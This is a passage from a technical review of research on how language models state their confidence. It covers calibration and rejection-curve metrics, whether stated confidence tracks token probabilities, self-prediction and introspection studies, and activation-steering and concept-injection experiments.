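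The choice between straight lines and steps matters most at the end of the curve, where accuracy is 100% by convention because the system withholds everything. If a method gives every answer the same confidence on a task where 65% of answers are right, its curve has two points, 65% with nothing withheld and 100% with everything withheld. A straight line between them gives an area of 0.83, even though the method can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Steps give an area of 0.65.

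These are the results for Qwen3-32B, averaged over four classification tasks:

| Method | AUARC with straight lines | AUARC with steps |
|---|---|---|
| Share of four sampled answers that agree | 0.808 (1st) | 0.683 (5th) |
| Stated confidence | 0.758 (2nd) | 0.713 (4th) |
| Stated confidence, asking for the two best guesses | 0.757 (3rd) | 0.731 (2nd) |
| Average of four stated confidences | 0.741 (4th) | 0.734 (1st) |
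| Token probability of the answer | 0.723 (5th) | 0.723 (3rd) |

The method that compares four samples can give only a handful of values, and it falls from first place to last when the points are joined differently. Token probabilities take so many values that how the points are joined makes no difference. Random scores had an area of 0.652, which suggests that the model was right about 65% of the time. If the points were joined with straight lines, the useless method above would therefore have beaten every method in the table.

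A coarser scale worked about as well in these tests. When Merdjanovska and colleagues asked for a confidence from 0 to 9, Qwen3-32B used seven values on the film reviews, mostly 8 and 9, and its average AUARC with steps was 0.716, compared with 0.713 on the 0–100 scale. Letting the model reason before answering made its reports only slightly more varied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the same patterns. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that common reinforcement-learning methods narrow the range of values a model states.

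### Recovering a finer number from the digits

When a model writes 95, it has chosen a 9 and then a 5, and it gave some probability to other digits each time. Merdjanovska and her co-authors use those probabilities to calculate an average:

confidence = 10 × Σ d × P(tens digit is d) + Σ d × P(units digit is d)

Each sum runs over the digits d from 0 to 9. Suppose the model gives the tens digit an 80% chance of being 9 and a 20% chance of being 8. After writing the 9, it gives the units digit a 70% chance of being 5, a 20% chance of being 0 and a 10% chance of being 8. The tens contribute 10 × (0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 8) = 88 and the units contribute 0.7 × 5 + 0.1 × 8 = 4.3, so the confidence is 92.3%. For another answer, the model might write 95 with a probability near 100% for each digit, and the confidence would be close to 95%.

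The formula is approximate because it uses units probabilities that apply only after a 9, and the model might have given the units digit different chances if it had written an 8 first. An exact average would need an extra run for every possible tens digit. The error is usually small because the tens digit matters much more. In the example, if the model would always have followed an 8 with a 5, the exact average would be 92.4%. The formula also assumes that each digit is a separate token, which is not true of every model, and it does not account for the third digit of 100.

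On the film reviews, the method increased the number of distinct confidence values from eight to 630, and it withheld 28.1% of labels instead of 39.7% to reach 98% accuracy. Over the four tasks, it raised the AUARC with steps from 0.713 to 0.736. Averaging four stated confidences gives about the same result but takes four times as much compute.

But the extra values add little information about which answers are right. The AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670, and the ECE hardly changed. Because AUROC counts ties as half, the small rise means that the finer differences separate right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than breaking each tie with a coin toss. Most of the benefit comes from having more places to set the threshold. In the film-review example, withholding at random would have worked about as well.

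Hsiao notes that the 2023 method G-Eval already averaged over token probabilities for AI judges, whose ratings also clustered on a few whole numbers. The main drawback of this averaging is that fewer and fewer commercial services provide the probabilities. Hsiao found that Anthropic has never offered them for Claude, and that Google offered them for Gemini 2.5 Pro but not for Gemini 3.0 Pro or 3.1 Pro. OpenAI provided them for the 20 most likely tokens with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but not at all with GPT-5. With GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, it provided them for at most five tokens, and only in some configurations. When the probabilities aren't available, an operator who wants finer values can average several stated confidences instead.

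### Words as a coarse scale

Outside experiments, chatbots usually express confidence in words such as "likely" or "almost certain". A prompt can define these words, as in the ten-phrase scale of *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, where "Highly likely" means 0.8 to 0.9. Ordinary conversation doesn't provide such definitions. A survey cited in *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (Sileo and Moens, 2022) found that people's median estimate for "highly likely" was 90%, the top of that range. The language models of 2022 had difficulty with such phrases unless they had extra training.

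Current models interpret expressions of likelihood much better. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to turn eleven expressions into numbers from 0 to 100, ten times each, and compared the averages with combined figures from 20 studies of people. The models put the expressions in the same order as people did, and nearly all of them placed "impossible", "even chance" and "certain" at 0, 50 and 100. They gave most of the other expressions higher numbers than people did. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people. Someone who reads "possible" in a chatbot's reply may therefore take it to mean a smaller chance than the number the model gives the word. People also disagree about "possible", with some putting it near zero and others near 50.

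Asking the models to explain their figures usually made them more consistent, but not always. GPT-5.4 nano once gave "impossible" a 90% chance. The open model gpt-oss-20b gave "almost certain" a 1% chance in one trial, because it had estimated how likely the prompt's wording was to appear in ordinary text.

Petridis and colleagues tested how much detail the words preserve. They gave each model a number, asked for a word or short phrase to describe it, and then asked in a separate conversation what number the phrase stood for. If 83 became "very likely" and "very likely" became 88, the error was 5. Each model did this 150 times.

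| Model | Different numbers returned | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 6.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 15.0 |
| Gemma 4 8B | 20 | 20.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 8 | 27.0 |

A perfectly consistent speaker with k evenly spaced phrases would have an average error of 25/k points. GPT-5.5's phrases were about as precise as a perfect scale with five or six levels, and Claude Opus 4.5's were about as precise as one with four. A larger vocabulary did not guarantee precision. Gemma 4 8B returned 20 different numbers, but it typically used about three different phrases when given the same number five times. Four models, all small, had average errors above 25, the error they would have had by ignoring the phrase and always answering 50.

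These tests show how precisely a model can use the words, but not whether it chooses the right one for its own confidence, and there is little evidence on that. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model wrongly claimed to be certain in 14% of uncertain cases when it answered in words and in 80% when it had to choose a number, usually the top value of 5. Words worked better for that model, even though numbers allow finer distinctions.

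The two formats can also give nearly unrelated results. Ghosh and colleagues collected models' confidence both as a number from 0 to 100 and as a verbal label. They had decided in advance that a correlation of at least 0.60 would show that both formats measured the same stable property. The correlation was 0.13, so for these models no conversion table could reliably turn one format into the other.

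## Whether stated confidence matches internal probability

On individual questions, a model's stated confidence usually tracks its internal probability only weakly. A comparison of 30 open models found an average correlation of 0.135 between stated confidence and token probability, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. With a correlation this weak, stated confidence would reveal little about internal probability even if the model used every number from 0 to 100.

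### From accuracy to agreement

Early studies compared each kind of confidence with whether the answers were correct. In 2022, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* found that large models' token probabilities were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. Kim and Kang recount how later results conflicted. Tian and colleagues reported in 2023 that stated numbers were better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling. Xiong and colleagues, in work first released that year, found that stated confidence was too high and less reliable than agreement among sampled answers. Kim and Kang have since shown that the result can depend on which prompt researchers use when they read the token probability.

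Comparing stated confidence with accuracy can't show whether it follows the model's internal probability. A model that always writes "85%", like the one in the earlier example, is well calibrated if 85% of its answers are correct, even if its internal probability varies from answer to answer.

In 2024, Kumar and colleagues tested the connection directly by correlating models' stated certainty with the token probabilities of their answers. They tested several GPT models and two small open models. The study used only multiple-choice questions, as Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) point out in *MetaFaith*. *Direct Confidence Alignment* (2025) later made this kind of agreement a training goal.

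### How strong the correlation is

The correlation of 0.135 comes from *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families answered questions from eight classification tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. The paper measured internal confidence as the token probability of the chosen option, divided by the total for all the options. If both measures followed bell curves, this correlation would mean that when a model is internally more confident in one of two answers, it also states higher confidence in that answer about 54% of the time.

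The correlation was higher, at 0.48, when Zhang and colleagues averaged both measures over all the questions for each combination of model, task and prompt. Much of this correlation arose because instruction-tuned models scored higher than base models on both measures. The correlation between averages was about zero among the instruction-tuned models alone and 0.26 among the base models alone. An operator deciding about one answer at a time can't rely on the 0.48 figure.

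The weak correlation partly reflects the crowding described in the previous section. Instruction-tuned models often had token probabilities near 1 and stated ratings near the top of the scale, and two numbers that hardly vary can't correlate strongly. Models whose ratings were more spread out tended to have higher correlations, meaning their ratings ranked the answers more like the internal probabilities did. But their ratings were also further from those probabilities on average.

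Telling the models to reflect their final-layer probabilities made no significant difference. Adding criticism, approval or irrelevant text to the prompt raised their stated confidence and weakened its correlation with the internal measure.

Other studies found similarly weak links. In *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026), two models' ratings of their confidence in their own translations had little or no correlation with token probabilities. Yet the two measures performed about equally well, which is possible if each picks up different errors. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that average stated confidence was close to average token-based confidence on multiple-choice questions, but that the rank correlation between them was weak or negative in most cases.

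*Oops, Wait* (2026) reports strong positive correlations for reasoning models, but it used a different internal measure. It compared the probabilities of discourse words typical of correct reasoning with those of words typical of incorrect reasoning. The result suggests that stated confidence follows how the reasoning is going, which may differ from the probability of the final answer.

### Whether hedging follows uncertainty

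Liu and colleagues tested whether 16 models used hedges such as "possibly" or "I think" when they were actually uncertain. They adapted the method from a smaller study of commercial models that Yona published with other colleagues in 2024. They took 1,000 questions from each of ten datasets, and an AI judge split every answer into claims and rated how decisive each sounded, from 0 to 1. They measured internal confidence as the share of 20 further samples that agreed with the claim.

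Each claim's faithfulness score is 1 minus the distance between its stated and internal confidence. A model that is nearly always sure could score well by never hedging, so the researchers sorted answers into ten bands of internal confidence and gave each band equal weight.

Without an instruction to express uncertainty, the models rarely hedged, and their average scores were between 0.36 and 0.54. With the best of five simple prompts for each dataset, the average scores rose to between 0.50 and 0.62. Yona and colleagues give scores of 0.5 to 0.7 for current leading models and describe 0.5 as the score of a model whose hedging is independent of its confidence.

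The 0.5 baseline is too low. If answers fill all ten bands, a model that always sounds certain scores 0.5, but a model that hedges every claim at 0.5 scores 0.75, because its average distance from the internal confidence is only 0.25. That model would outscore all 16 models even though its hedges carry no information. A score of 0.62 is therefore no evidence that a model's hedges follow its uncertainty, and some of the improvement from prompting could come from hedging everything a little more. Some scores on single datasets were below 0.25, the lowest possible value when every band has answers, so empty bands must have affected them.

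Liu and colleagues also checked whether each model hedged more on datasets where it was less certain on average, a test that avoids the problem with uniform hedging. The rank correlations ranged from −0.22 to 0.65 and were statistically significant for only two of the 16 models. Prompts that encouraged models to reflect on their own confidence raised the faithfulness score by up to 61%, and 83% of the time human judges preferred the resulting answers to those from a simple request for hedging.

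### Whether reasoning first helps

A model that reasons before answering has more to base its stated confidence on. In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) tested this on DeepSeek R1-32B with 270 questions about facts and mathematics. They controlled the reasoning's length by cutting it off at a set number of tokens, or by adding "Wait" whenever the model tried to stop early.

Without reasoning, the AUROC of stated confidence was 0.56, barely better than guessing. With a few hundred tokens of reasoning, it reached 0.80. The model remained about 95% confident in its right answers, while its average confidence in wrong ones fell to about 80%. Solving more problems explains only part of the improvement. On factual questions, 200 tokens of reasoning raised the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84 but accuracy only from 51% to 53%.

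For comparison, Podolak and Verma sampled ten answers without reasoning and measured how much they varied in meaning. This variation predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.89 on the factual questions, and stated confidence after reasoning came close to that. But the study compared each measure with correctness, not with the other measure, so it gives only indirect evidence that reasoning brings stated confidence closer to the internal measure.

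Podolak and Verma argue that DeepSeek has no hidden confidence to report and instead summarizes the alternatives it has written down. As evidence, they had GPT-4o-mini read DeepSeek's reasoning and estimate how uncertain the final answer would be. With the longest reasoning, its estimates had an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.85 for DeepSeek's own reports. But the prompt had told DeepSeek to keep reassessing its confidence as it reasoned, and its reasoning included remarks such as "I'm pretty confident about that." If DeepSeek had a hidden signal, it could have written that signal into the text, where GPT-4o-mini could read it. The confidence representation that Kumaran and colleagues found in Gemma also suggests that at least some models have such a signal.

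### Why a match does not show introspection

A model's stated confidence can follow its internal probability simply because some questions look hard. One question in Podolak and Verma's set is what year Augustus De Morgan published the article "Trochoidal Curve" in the *Penny Cyclopaedia*, and a reader can tell that a language model is less likely to know this than the capital of Australia.

Researchers disagree about how much more a report needs before it counts as introspection. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) require only that the report be accurate and caused by the internal state it describes. Their example is a model that writes a passage and then correctly infers from the passage's style that its sampling temperature is low. The temperature affected the report through the text.

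Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this would make a sleeper introspective if someone took her temperature and showed her the thermometer when she woke up. They require privileged access, meaning the model's report must be more reliable than anything an outsider could produce with the same or less computation. When they asked four models for a "crazy" sentence, the models nearly always reported a high sampling temperature, whatever the real setting. Models were also no better at judging their own temperature than another model's.

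In a general test, researchers give model A and a second model the same outside information about A and ask both to predict something about A. If A predicts better, it may be drawing on information that only A has. The comparison is informative only if the second model is good enough at the task.

### A model that predicts itself better

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) applied the test to models' behaviour. They asked a model about the reply it would give to a prompt, with questions such as "What would be the second character of your response?", and compared its prediction with its actual reply. The model had to predict without first writing out any reasoning.

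Without special training, models predicted their own behaviour about as well as always guessing the most common answer would. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and trained other models on the same number of examples of that model's behaviour. They tested all the models on kinds of task that weren't in the training data. Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's correctly only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6% of the time. Giving GPT-4o more examples of Llama's behaviour didn't close the gap, because its accuracy levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5's advantage in predicting itself was less than one percentage point.

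The study's closest test of confidence was whether models could predict the probabilities of their own outputs. If a model asked to continue a list of animals writes "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, its second character is "a" 70% of the time. When asked to predict that character, a well-calibrated model should answer "a" on 70% of runs. After training on its own behaviour, Llama's predictions differed from its behaviour by 8.7 points on average, down from 23.0 before training. When GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour, the average difference was 21.3 points. The training examples included only the most likely answer to each prompt, so Llama couldn't have learned the probabilities from them directly.

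Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 replies from another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions about itself matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. They suggest that the model simulates its reply internally and then identifies the property it was asked to predict. This would explain why it failed to predict properties of long replies, such as the name of the main character in a story it would write. The training did not consistently improve other kinds of self-knowledge.

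### Models with no special knowledge of their own probabilities

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, found no such advantage in 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. They used pairs of sentences that differ slightly, one grammatical and one not, and measured each model's preference in two ways:

- the direct preference is log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2), where P is the probability the model gives to the whole sentence;
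- the prompted preference comes from asking, for example, which is the better English sentence, and comparing the log probabilities of the replies "1" and "2".

If a model can consult its own sentence probabilities, its prompted preferences should match its own direct preferences better than they match those of other models. But similarity alone could also produce this result, because a model is more similar to itself than to other models. Song and colleagues therefore included nearly identical models, such as versions of the same OLMo model trained from different random seeds. A model with privileged access should predict its own preferences better than those of a nearly identical model.

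Models' prompted answers predicted their own direct preferences no better than those of near-twins or other members of the same family, and only slightly better than those of unrelated models, by about 0.03. The analysis used the 294 sentence pairs on which the models disagreed most, and the correlation between prompted and direct preferences never exceeded 0.25, even within one model. After adjustment for how similar the models' direct preferences were, a model's match with itself was slightly lower than expected. A second experiment, in which models chose which of two words better continued a text, gave the same result with 1,000 items each from Wikipedia, recent news, grammatical nonsense and random words.

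Song and colleagues offer two explanations for Binder's contrary finding. Binder's models had special training in predicting themselves, and the comparison didn't control for similarity between models. GPT-4o and Llama differ in many ways, so Llama might predict itself better simply because its guesses resemble its own replies. Binder and colleagues had ruled out some simpler explanations, such as Llama's behaviour following an easy rule, which GPT-4o should have learned too. But they didn't test a model very similar to Llama, as they would need to do to address Song's objection.

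Even that comparison might not settle the matter. If Llama predicts its reply by simulating it, a nearly identical model could predict Llama's reply almost as well by simulating its own. Song's test would then find no privileged access, even though Llama would still be using its own internal processes to answer. The two studies also tested different things. Song's questions were about English, not the model's probabilities, and a model can correctly judge a sentence to be grammatical while giving it a low probability because its words are rare. Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger commercial models, which don't provide the necessary probabilities, might do better.

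Later results are also divided. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, found that recent models, without special training, predicted their own behaviour better than other models did. The tasks included predicting a particular word of a reply and a choice in an ethical dilemma. The main comparison set each model against an average of others, so it has the same weakness about similarity. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to judge claims about how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour. Neither model judged claims about itself better than the other model did after the same training.

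### Whether a model knows best when it is right

The most relevant question for confidence is whether a model has special knowledge of its own correctness. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* gave some evidence that it does, since a model was better calibrated about its own knowledge than a second model trained on the same data. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found the opposite. A model trained on the records of many models predicted other models' correctness as well as its own, and did better than models trained only to predict themselves.

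In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using the internal activity of either that model or another model reading the same question. On full test sets, the other model's activity was usually just as informative. A partial explanation is that the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions, so evidence that one model will answer correctly is also good evidence that the other will.

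When Ashuach and colleagues looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, probes on the model's own activity did about 5% better on factual questions than probes on the other model's activity, but no better in mathematics. This selection probably exaggerates the advantage, because it keeps only questions on which the other model's knowledge is misleading. The experiment used no self-reports, so it shows that a model has some private information about its factual knowledge, but not that the model's stated confidence reflects that information.

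### Large differences and small ones

A weak correlation can still help to order answers whose internal probabilities are far apart. Suppose the internal probabilities have a standard deviation of 20 points, and stated confidence follows them in a straight line with bell-shaped noise. For two answers that differ by d points, the chance that the one with the higher internal probability also gets the higher stated confidence is

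Φ[(d/20) × r/√(2(1 − r²))]

where r is the correlation and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value.

| Correlation | Right order when 5 points apart | Right order when 40 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 | 51% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 54% | 79% |
| 0.9 | 64% | 99.8% |
| 0.99 | 89% | Almost 100% |

Even with a correlation of 0.9, far higher than is typical for token probabilities, stated confidence would put many pairs of answers whose internal probabilities differ by five points in the wrong order. A high correlation therefore wouldn't show that stated confidence tracks such small differences, though it could carry a little information about them even if the correlation were low. Distinguishing a model that orders 51% of pairs correctly from one that guesses takes about 20,000 independent pairs of answers, and Zhang and colleagues used at most 200 questions per task.

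The measurements were also too coarse to detect small differences. The models in Zhang's study rated their confidence from 0 to 10, so each step was worth ten percentage points. Liu and colleagues estimated internal confidence from 20 samples, which gives a standard error of about 11 points when half of the samples agree. Binder and colleagues also drew 20 samples per prompt, and their average error of 8.7 points for Llama is the most precise match among these results, but it comes from a single task about the second letter of an animal's name. Song and colleagues had continuous numbers for both the stated and internal measures, but they measured preferences between sentences, not confidence in answers.

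One small experiment suggests that finer-grained confidence reports can contain useful information. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 nano answer each question 16 times and took the most common answer, which was right 73.1% of the time. Weighting each answer by the model's stated confidence raised accuracy to 75.3% with three verbal levels and to 78.3% with a 0–10 scale. However, the 0–10 scale also gave confident answers more weight relative to doubtful ones, and the prompts differed, so the extra levels may not explain the whole gain.

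None of these studies directly tested whether a model can report a difference of a few points in its internal probability. Such a test would compare pairs of answers whose token probabilities differed by, say, five points when the model produced them, and check whether its stated confidences fall in the same order. It would also need a second model that sees the same questions and answers and has been trained the same way on the first model's record. If the second model ordered the pairs equally well, the small differences could be inferred without access to the first model's internals.

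## What happens when researchers alter the confidence signal inside a model

To test whether a signal inside the network affects the confidence a model states, researchers change the suspected signal and leave the text as it was. If the stated confidence changes, the signal is one of its causes. A correlation between stated and internal confidence can't show this, because an easy-looking question can raise both.

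### Steering, patching and swapping

All three methods edit the vectors that a model computes for each token at each layer. In *activation steering*, researchers add another vector to one of these. To make a vector for high confidence, they average the vectors from answers the model gave high confidence ratings, then subtract the average from answers it gave low ratings. Adding the difference to a vector from a new answer should raise the model's confidence rating for that answer, and subtracting it should lower the rating.

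In *patching*, researchers copy a vector from one run into another. They usually damage the second run first, for instance by blanking out the answer, and copy in a single vector from an undamaged run. If the confidence rating recovers, that vector carried some of the missing information. A *swap* is a patch between different questions, such as putting a vector from a doubtful answer into a run with a confident one.

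Probes can't show this. Kumaran and colleagues could decode Gemma 3 27B's confidence from several tokens where steering had no effect on its rating.

### Whether the model stores its confidence with the answer

Kumaran and colleagues compared two hypotheses. A model might compute its confidence only when asked, from the question and the answer. Or it might evaluate the answer while generating it, store the result, and retrieve it later.

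The prompt contained a trivia question and Gemma's earlier answer, followed by a line break, the ten-phrase confidence scale and "Confidence:". A token's vector can depend only on the text before it, so the vector at the line break cannot reflect the request for a rating, which comes later. If Gemma computed confidence only on request, there would be no confidence signal at the line break to steer.

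The researchers built a steering vector from 25 answers that Gemma had rated "Almost certain" and 25 it had rated "No chance". They added or subtracted it at one token and one layer at a time, using 200 questions for each combination. At the line break, this clearly raised or lowered the ratings. The same treatment did nothing at the very next token, or at the last token before the answer. It also worked at the final colon, where Gemma produces the rating, but only in later layers. Four other interventions gave the same order (Gemma has 62 layers):

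| Intervention | Layers with the largest effect at the line break | Layers with the largest effect at the final colon |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | 21–25 | 30–35 |
| Restoring the vector after damaging the answer | 25 | After 30 |
| Replacing the vector with an average | 25 | After 30 |
| Swapping vectors between questions | 26 | Later than at the line break |
| Blocking the token from reading earlier ones | 22–28 | 30–36 |

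In the second test, the researchers replaced the answer's tokens with averages, and Gemma's confidence fell to the lowest level. Restoring only the line-break vector at layer 25 recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token's vector recovered none.

The swap experiment tested whether the line-break vector held confidence itself or only the content of the answer, from which Gemma later computed its confidence. Giving a confident answer the line-break vector from a doubtful one lowered its confidence rating, and the reverse swap raised the doubtful answer's rating. Any foreign vector can disturb a run, so the researchers also swapped vectors between answers with similar ratings to measure that effect. Swaps between confident and doubtful answers shifted the ratings by more than this.

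The last experiment blocked attention, the process by which one token's vector draws on the vectors of earlier tokens. With a short prompt that asked for a rating from 0 to 9, blocking attention from the final colon to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than a control did. Blocking attention from the colon to the line break changed about 21%. Gemma therefore seems to retrieve a stored assessment rather than start again from the question.

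Most of these effects are partial, so the line break is unlikely to be the only route. With the longer ten-phrase prompt, blocking the colon from reading the line break had no effect, probably because the information could travel through the many tokens in between. It is also less certain that Gemma stores its confidence when nothing hints at an evaluation, because the prompt began by announcing a question and Gemma's earlier answer, which might itself have triggered an assessment.

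### What the stored signal adds to token probability

Kumaran and colleagues then tested how well the answer's token probabilities predicted Gemma's ratings. Six summaries of the log probabilities (the mean, minimum, maximum and variance, and the values for the first and last tokens) together explained 10% of the variance in the ratings. Adding the line-break vector at layer 40 explained a further 38%.

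The 38% is not a precise measure of what Gemma uses. Layer 40 comes well after the layers where steering the line break worked best, and a regression can pick up information that plays no part in the rating. The figure also depends on how the researchers fit the regression, since in another analysis they predicted about 75% of the variance from the line-break vector alone. Still, the stored signal clearly contains much more information about the rating than the token probabilities do.

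The vector at the last token before the answer directly determines the probabilities of the answer's first token. Steering it, patching it or replacing it with an average left Gemma's ratings unchanged. This also suggests that the ratings come from a separate assessment, made after the answer was complete.

However, the stated ratings were no more accurate than the average log probability of the answer's tokens. The ratings separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.75 for the log probability.

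The main results also held when Gemma rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and when it answered mathematics problems or multiple-choice questions. Qwen 2.5 7B showed the same pattern, though steering affected it less. In Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters, patching and swapping at the line break worked, but replacing the vector with an average had no effect. Magistral's written reasoning also carried information about its confidence, increasingly towards the end, and the model could probably use that at the final colon instead. About 92% of Magistral's ratings were "Almost certain", and swaps mostly raised low ratings and barely changed high ones. All three are open models of moderate size, so larger commercial models may work differently.

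### Whether ratings move smoothly or jump

Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma by adding vectors with 3%, 6%, 15% and 30% of the usual vector length. They describe the effect on ratings as graded, but they averaged it over many questions, and an average can rise smoothly even if the rating for each question jumps.

Gemma always wrote the phrase with the highest logit. Suppose that for one answer the logit for "Highly likely" is 1 higher than the logit for "Almost certain", and that each unit of steering strength reduces this gap by 0.5. The rating stays the same until the strength passes 2, then rises ten points at once. For an answer with a gap of 2, the same jump happens at a strength of 4. Across 200 questions the jumps happen at different strengths, so the average rating rises gradually.

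Sampling the rating at a temperature of 1 would reveal smaller changes over many runs. If those two phrases were the only candidates, reducing the lead from 1 to 0.5 would raise the chance of "Almost certain" from 27% to 38%, a difference that a few hundred replies could show.

Gemma's ratings also vary for other reasons. When the confidence instructions came before the question and Gemma rated its answer in the same run, its ratings correlated at only 0.63 with those it gave the same answers later. This variation would make it hard to detect the effect of a change in the internal signal that moves the rating by a few points.

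Strong steering can also produce vectors that never occur naturally. When the change was 6% of the vectors' usual length, the steered line-break vectors were about as similar to the originals as two ordinary line-break vectors are to each other. At 15%, their similarity was slightly outside the usual range, although Kumaran and colleagues describe it as within that range. Their better defence against this concern is that equally large changes at the next token had no effect.

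### Noticing an injected concept

More evidence on graded reports comes from experiments that alter a model's vectors and test whether it notices. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) introduced the best-known version, *concept injection*. Lindsey recorded the vector a Claude model formed when asked to talk about a word such as "dust" and subtracted the average vector for other words. He then told the model that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into its mind, added the vector during the conversation, and asked whether the model detected anything.

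At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. A detection counted only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the word, so that it couldn't have worked out the answer from its own reply. It had no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, so its true false-alarm rate is probably below 3%. Injections didn't make it answer yes more often to unrelated questions.

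Claude succeeded most often at medium strengths. At low strengths it usually denied that anything had happened, and at high strengths it became absorbed in the concept or wrote garbled text. Random vectors had to be much larger before Claude detected any, and at that size it detected 9 out of 100.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9% of coherent replies and Llama 3.1 405B in 31.7%. Neither had a false alarm, but with only 30 and 50 control trials, this result is quite compatible with true false-alarm rates of 5%. The models named the right concept far less often, at most 13.9% and 12.9% of the time, and these are the figures to compare with Lindsey's 20%.

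When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. Wrong guesses in both models tended towards common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever the researchers had injected. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is. When the researchers wrote the concept word into the conversation beforehand, the models became much better at naming the concept but only somewhat better at detecting it, which suggests that naming and detecting are separate processes.

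A zero false-alarm rate on undisturbed trials also doesn't rule out plainly false claims during injections, which Qwen sometimes made. At one of the better combinations of layer and injection strength, it reported feeling as though it had hands in 29% of trials and agreed in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many other layers, it was as likely to say that a different model had received an injection as that it had received one itself. Lederman and Mahowald still found a real effect at the layers where Qwen reported its own injections more often than anything else.

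### Comparing the strength of disturbances

*Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, can judge how strong an injection is. It first found that strong injections in the earliest layer raised Llama's tendency to answer "yes" about equally when the question was whether it detected an injection (3.19 logits) and when the question was whether humans can breathe underwater (3.22 logits). Llama's apparent 97% accuracy at detecting these injections, after a correction for its usual preference for "no", was therefore not evidence that it could detect them.

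A general shift towards "yes" can't help a model choose between two sentences, so the researchers injected the same concept into both at different strengths and asked which injection was stronger. They then swapped the strengths to cancel out any preference for the first or second sentence. For injections in layer 3, Llama chose correctly 83% of the time when the strengths were 3 and 7, and 73% when they were 2 and 6. Accuracy was lower for 3 and 5. For injections in layer 15 or later, accuracy was no better than chance.

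This is direct evidence of graded sensitivity, but the resolution is poor. If sensitivity is proportional to the difference in strength, the 83% result for a difference of 4 implies about 59% for a difference of 1. Even the 83% slightly overstates the model's accuracy, because Hahami and colleagues subtracted Llama's positional preference from its logits before scoring, which a user reading its replies couldn't do.

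Llama could also identify which of ten sentences contained an injection, with up to 88% accuracy. Hahami and colleagues argue that injecting at early layers works better because it leaves enough later layers to carry the information to the end of the prompt and turn it into an answer, while the network gradually returns to its normal state.

In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) used random perturbations instead of concepts. They either set randomly chosen entries of the activation vectors to zero (dropout) or added noise. They showed each of eight open models one sentence and asked whether a perturbation had been applied. All eleven strengths they tested were weak enough for the model to still answer simple questions about the text.

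Without disturbance, no model answered yes more than 12.6% of the time. At the highest strength, most answered yes at least 66% of the time under dropout and at least 95.9% under noise. For five of the eight models, the share of yes answers rose along a roughly S-shaped curve. Control questions, such as whether an English sentence was in French, showed that the noise didn't just make the models answer yes to everything.

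Each reply is only a yes or a no, so the smooth curve again comes from many trials. If a model's yes rate rises from 16% to 96% over the ten steps between the lowest and highest strengths, each step adds 8 percentage points on average. Comparing one reply from each of two neighbouring strengths would then give the right order 54% of the time, counting each tie as half right.

### Whether models detect the intervention or only that something is odd

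Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that researchers must first rule out a simpler explanation for these results, that the model detects only that something is unusual. An injection makes the model's state unusual, but so can a strange prompt. In Lindsey's experiment, every unusual trial was an injection, so a model that could detect only unusual states would have scored just as well as one that could identify injections.

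Researchers added trials with no injection, in which the user told the model it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B had reproduced Lindsey's pattern in the original test, but both often mistook these prompts for injections. When asked to choose between an altered prompt, an altered internal state and no change, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly chose no change. Gemma 3 27B also failed to tell the two kinds of manipulation apart.

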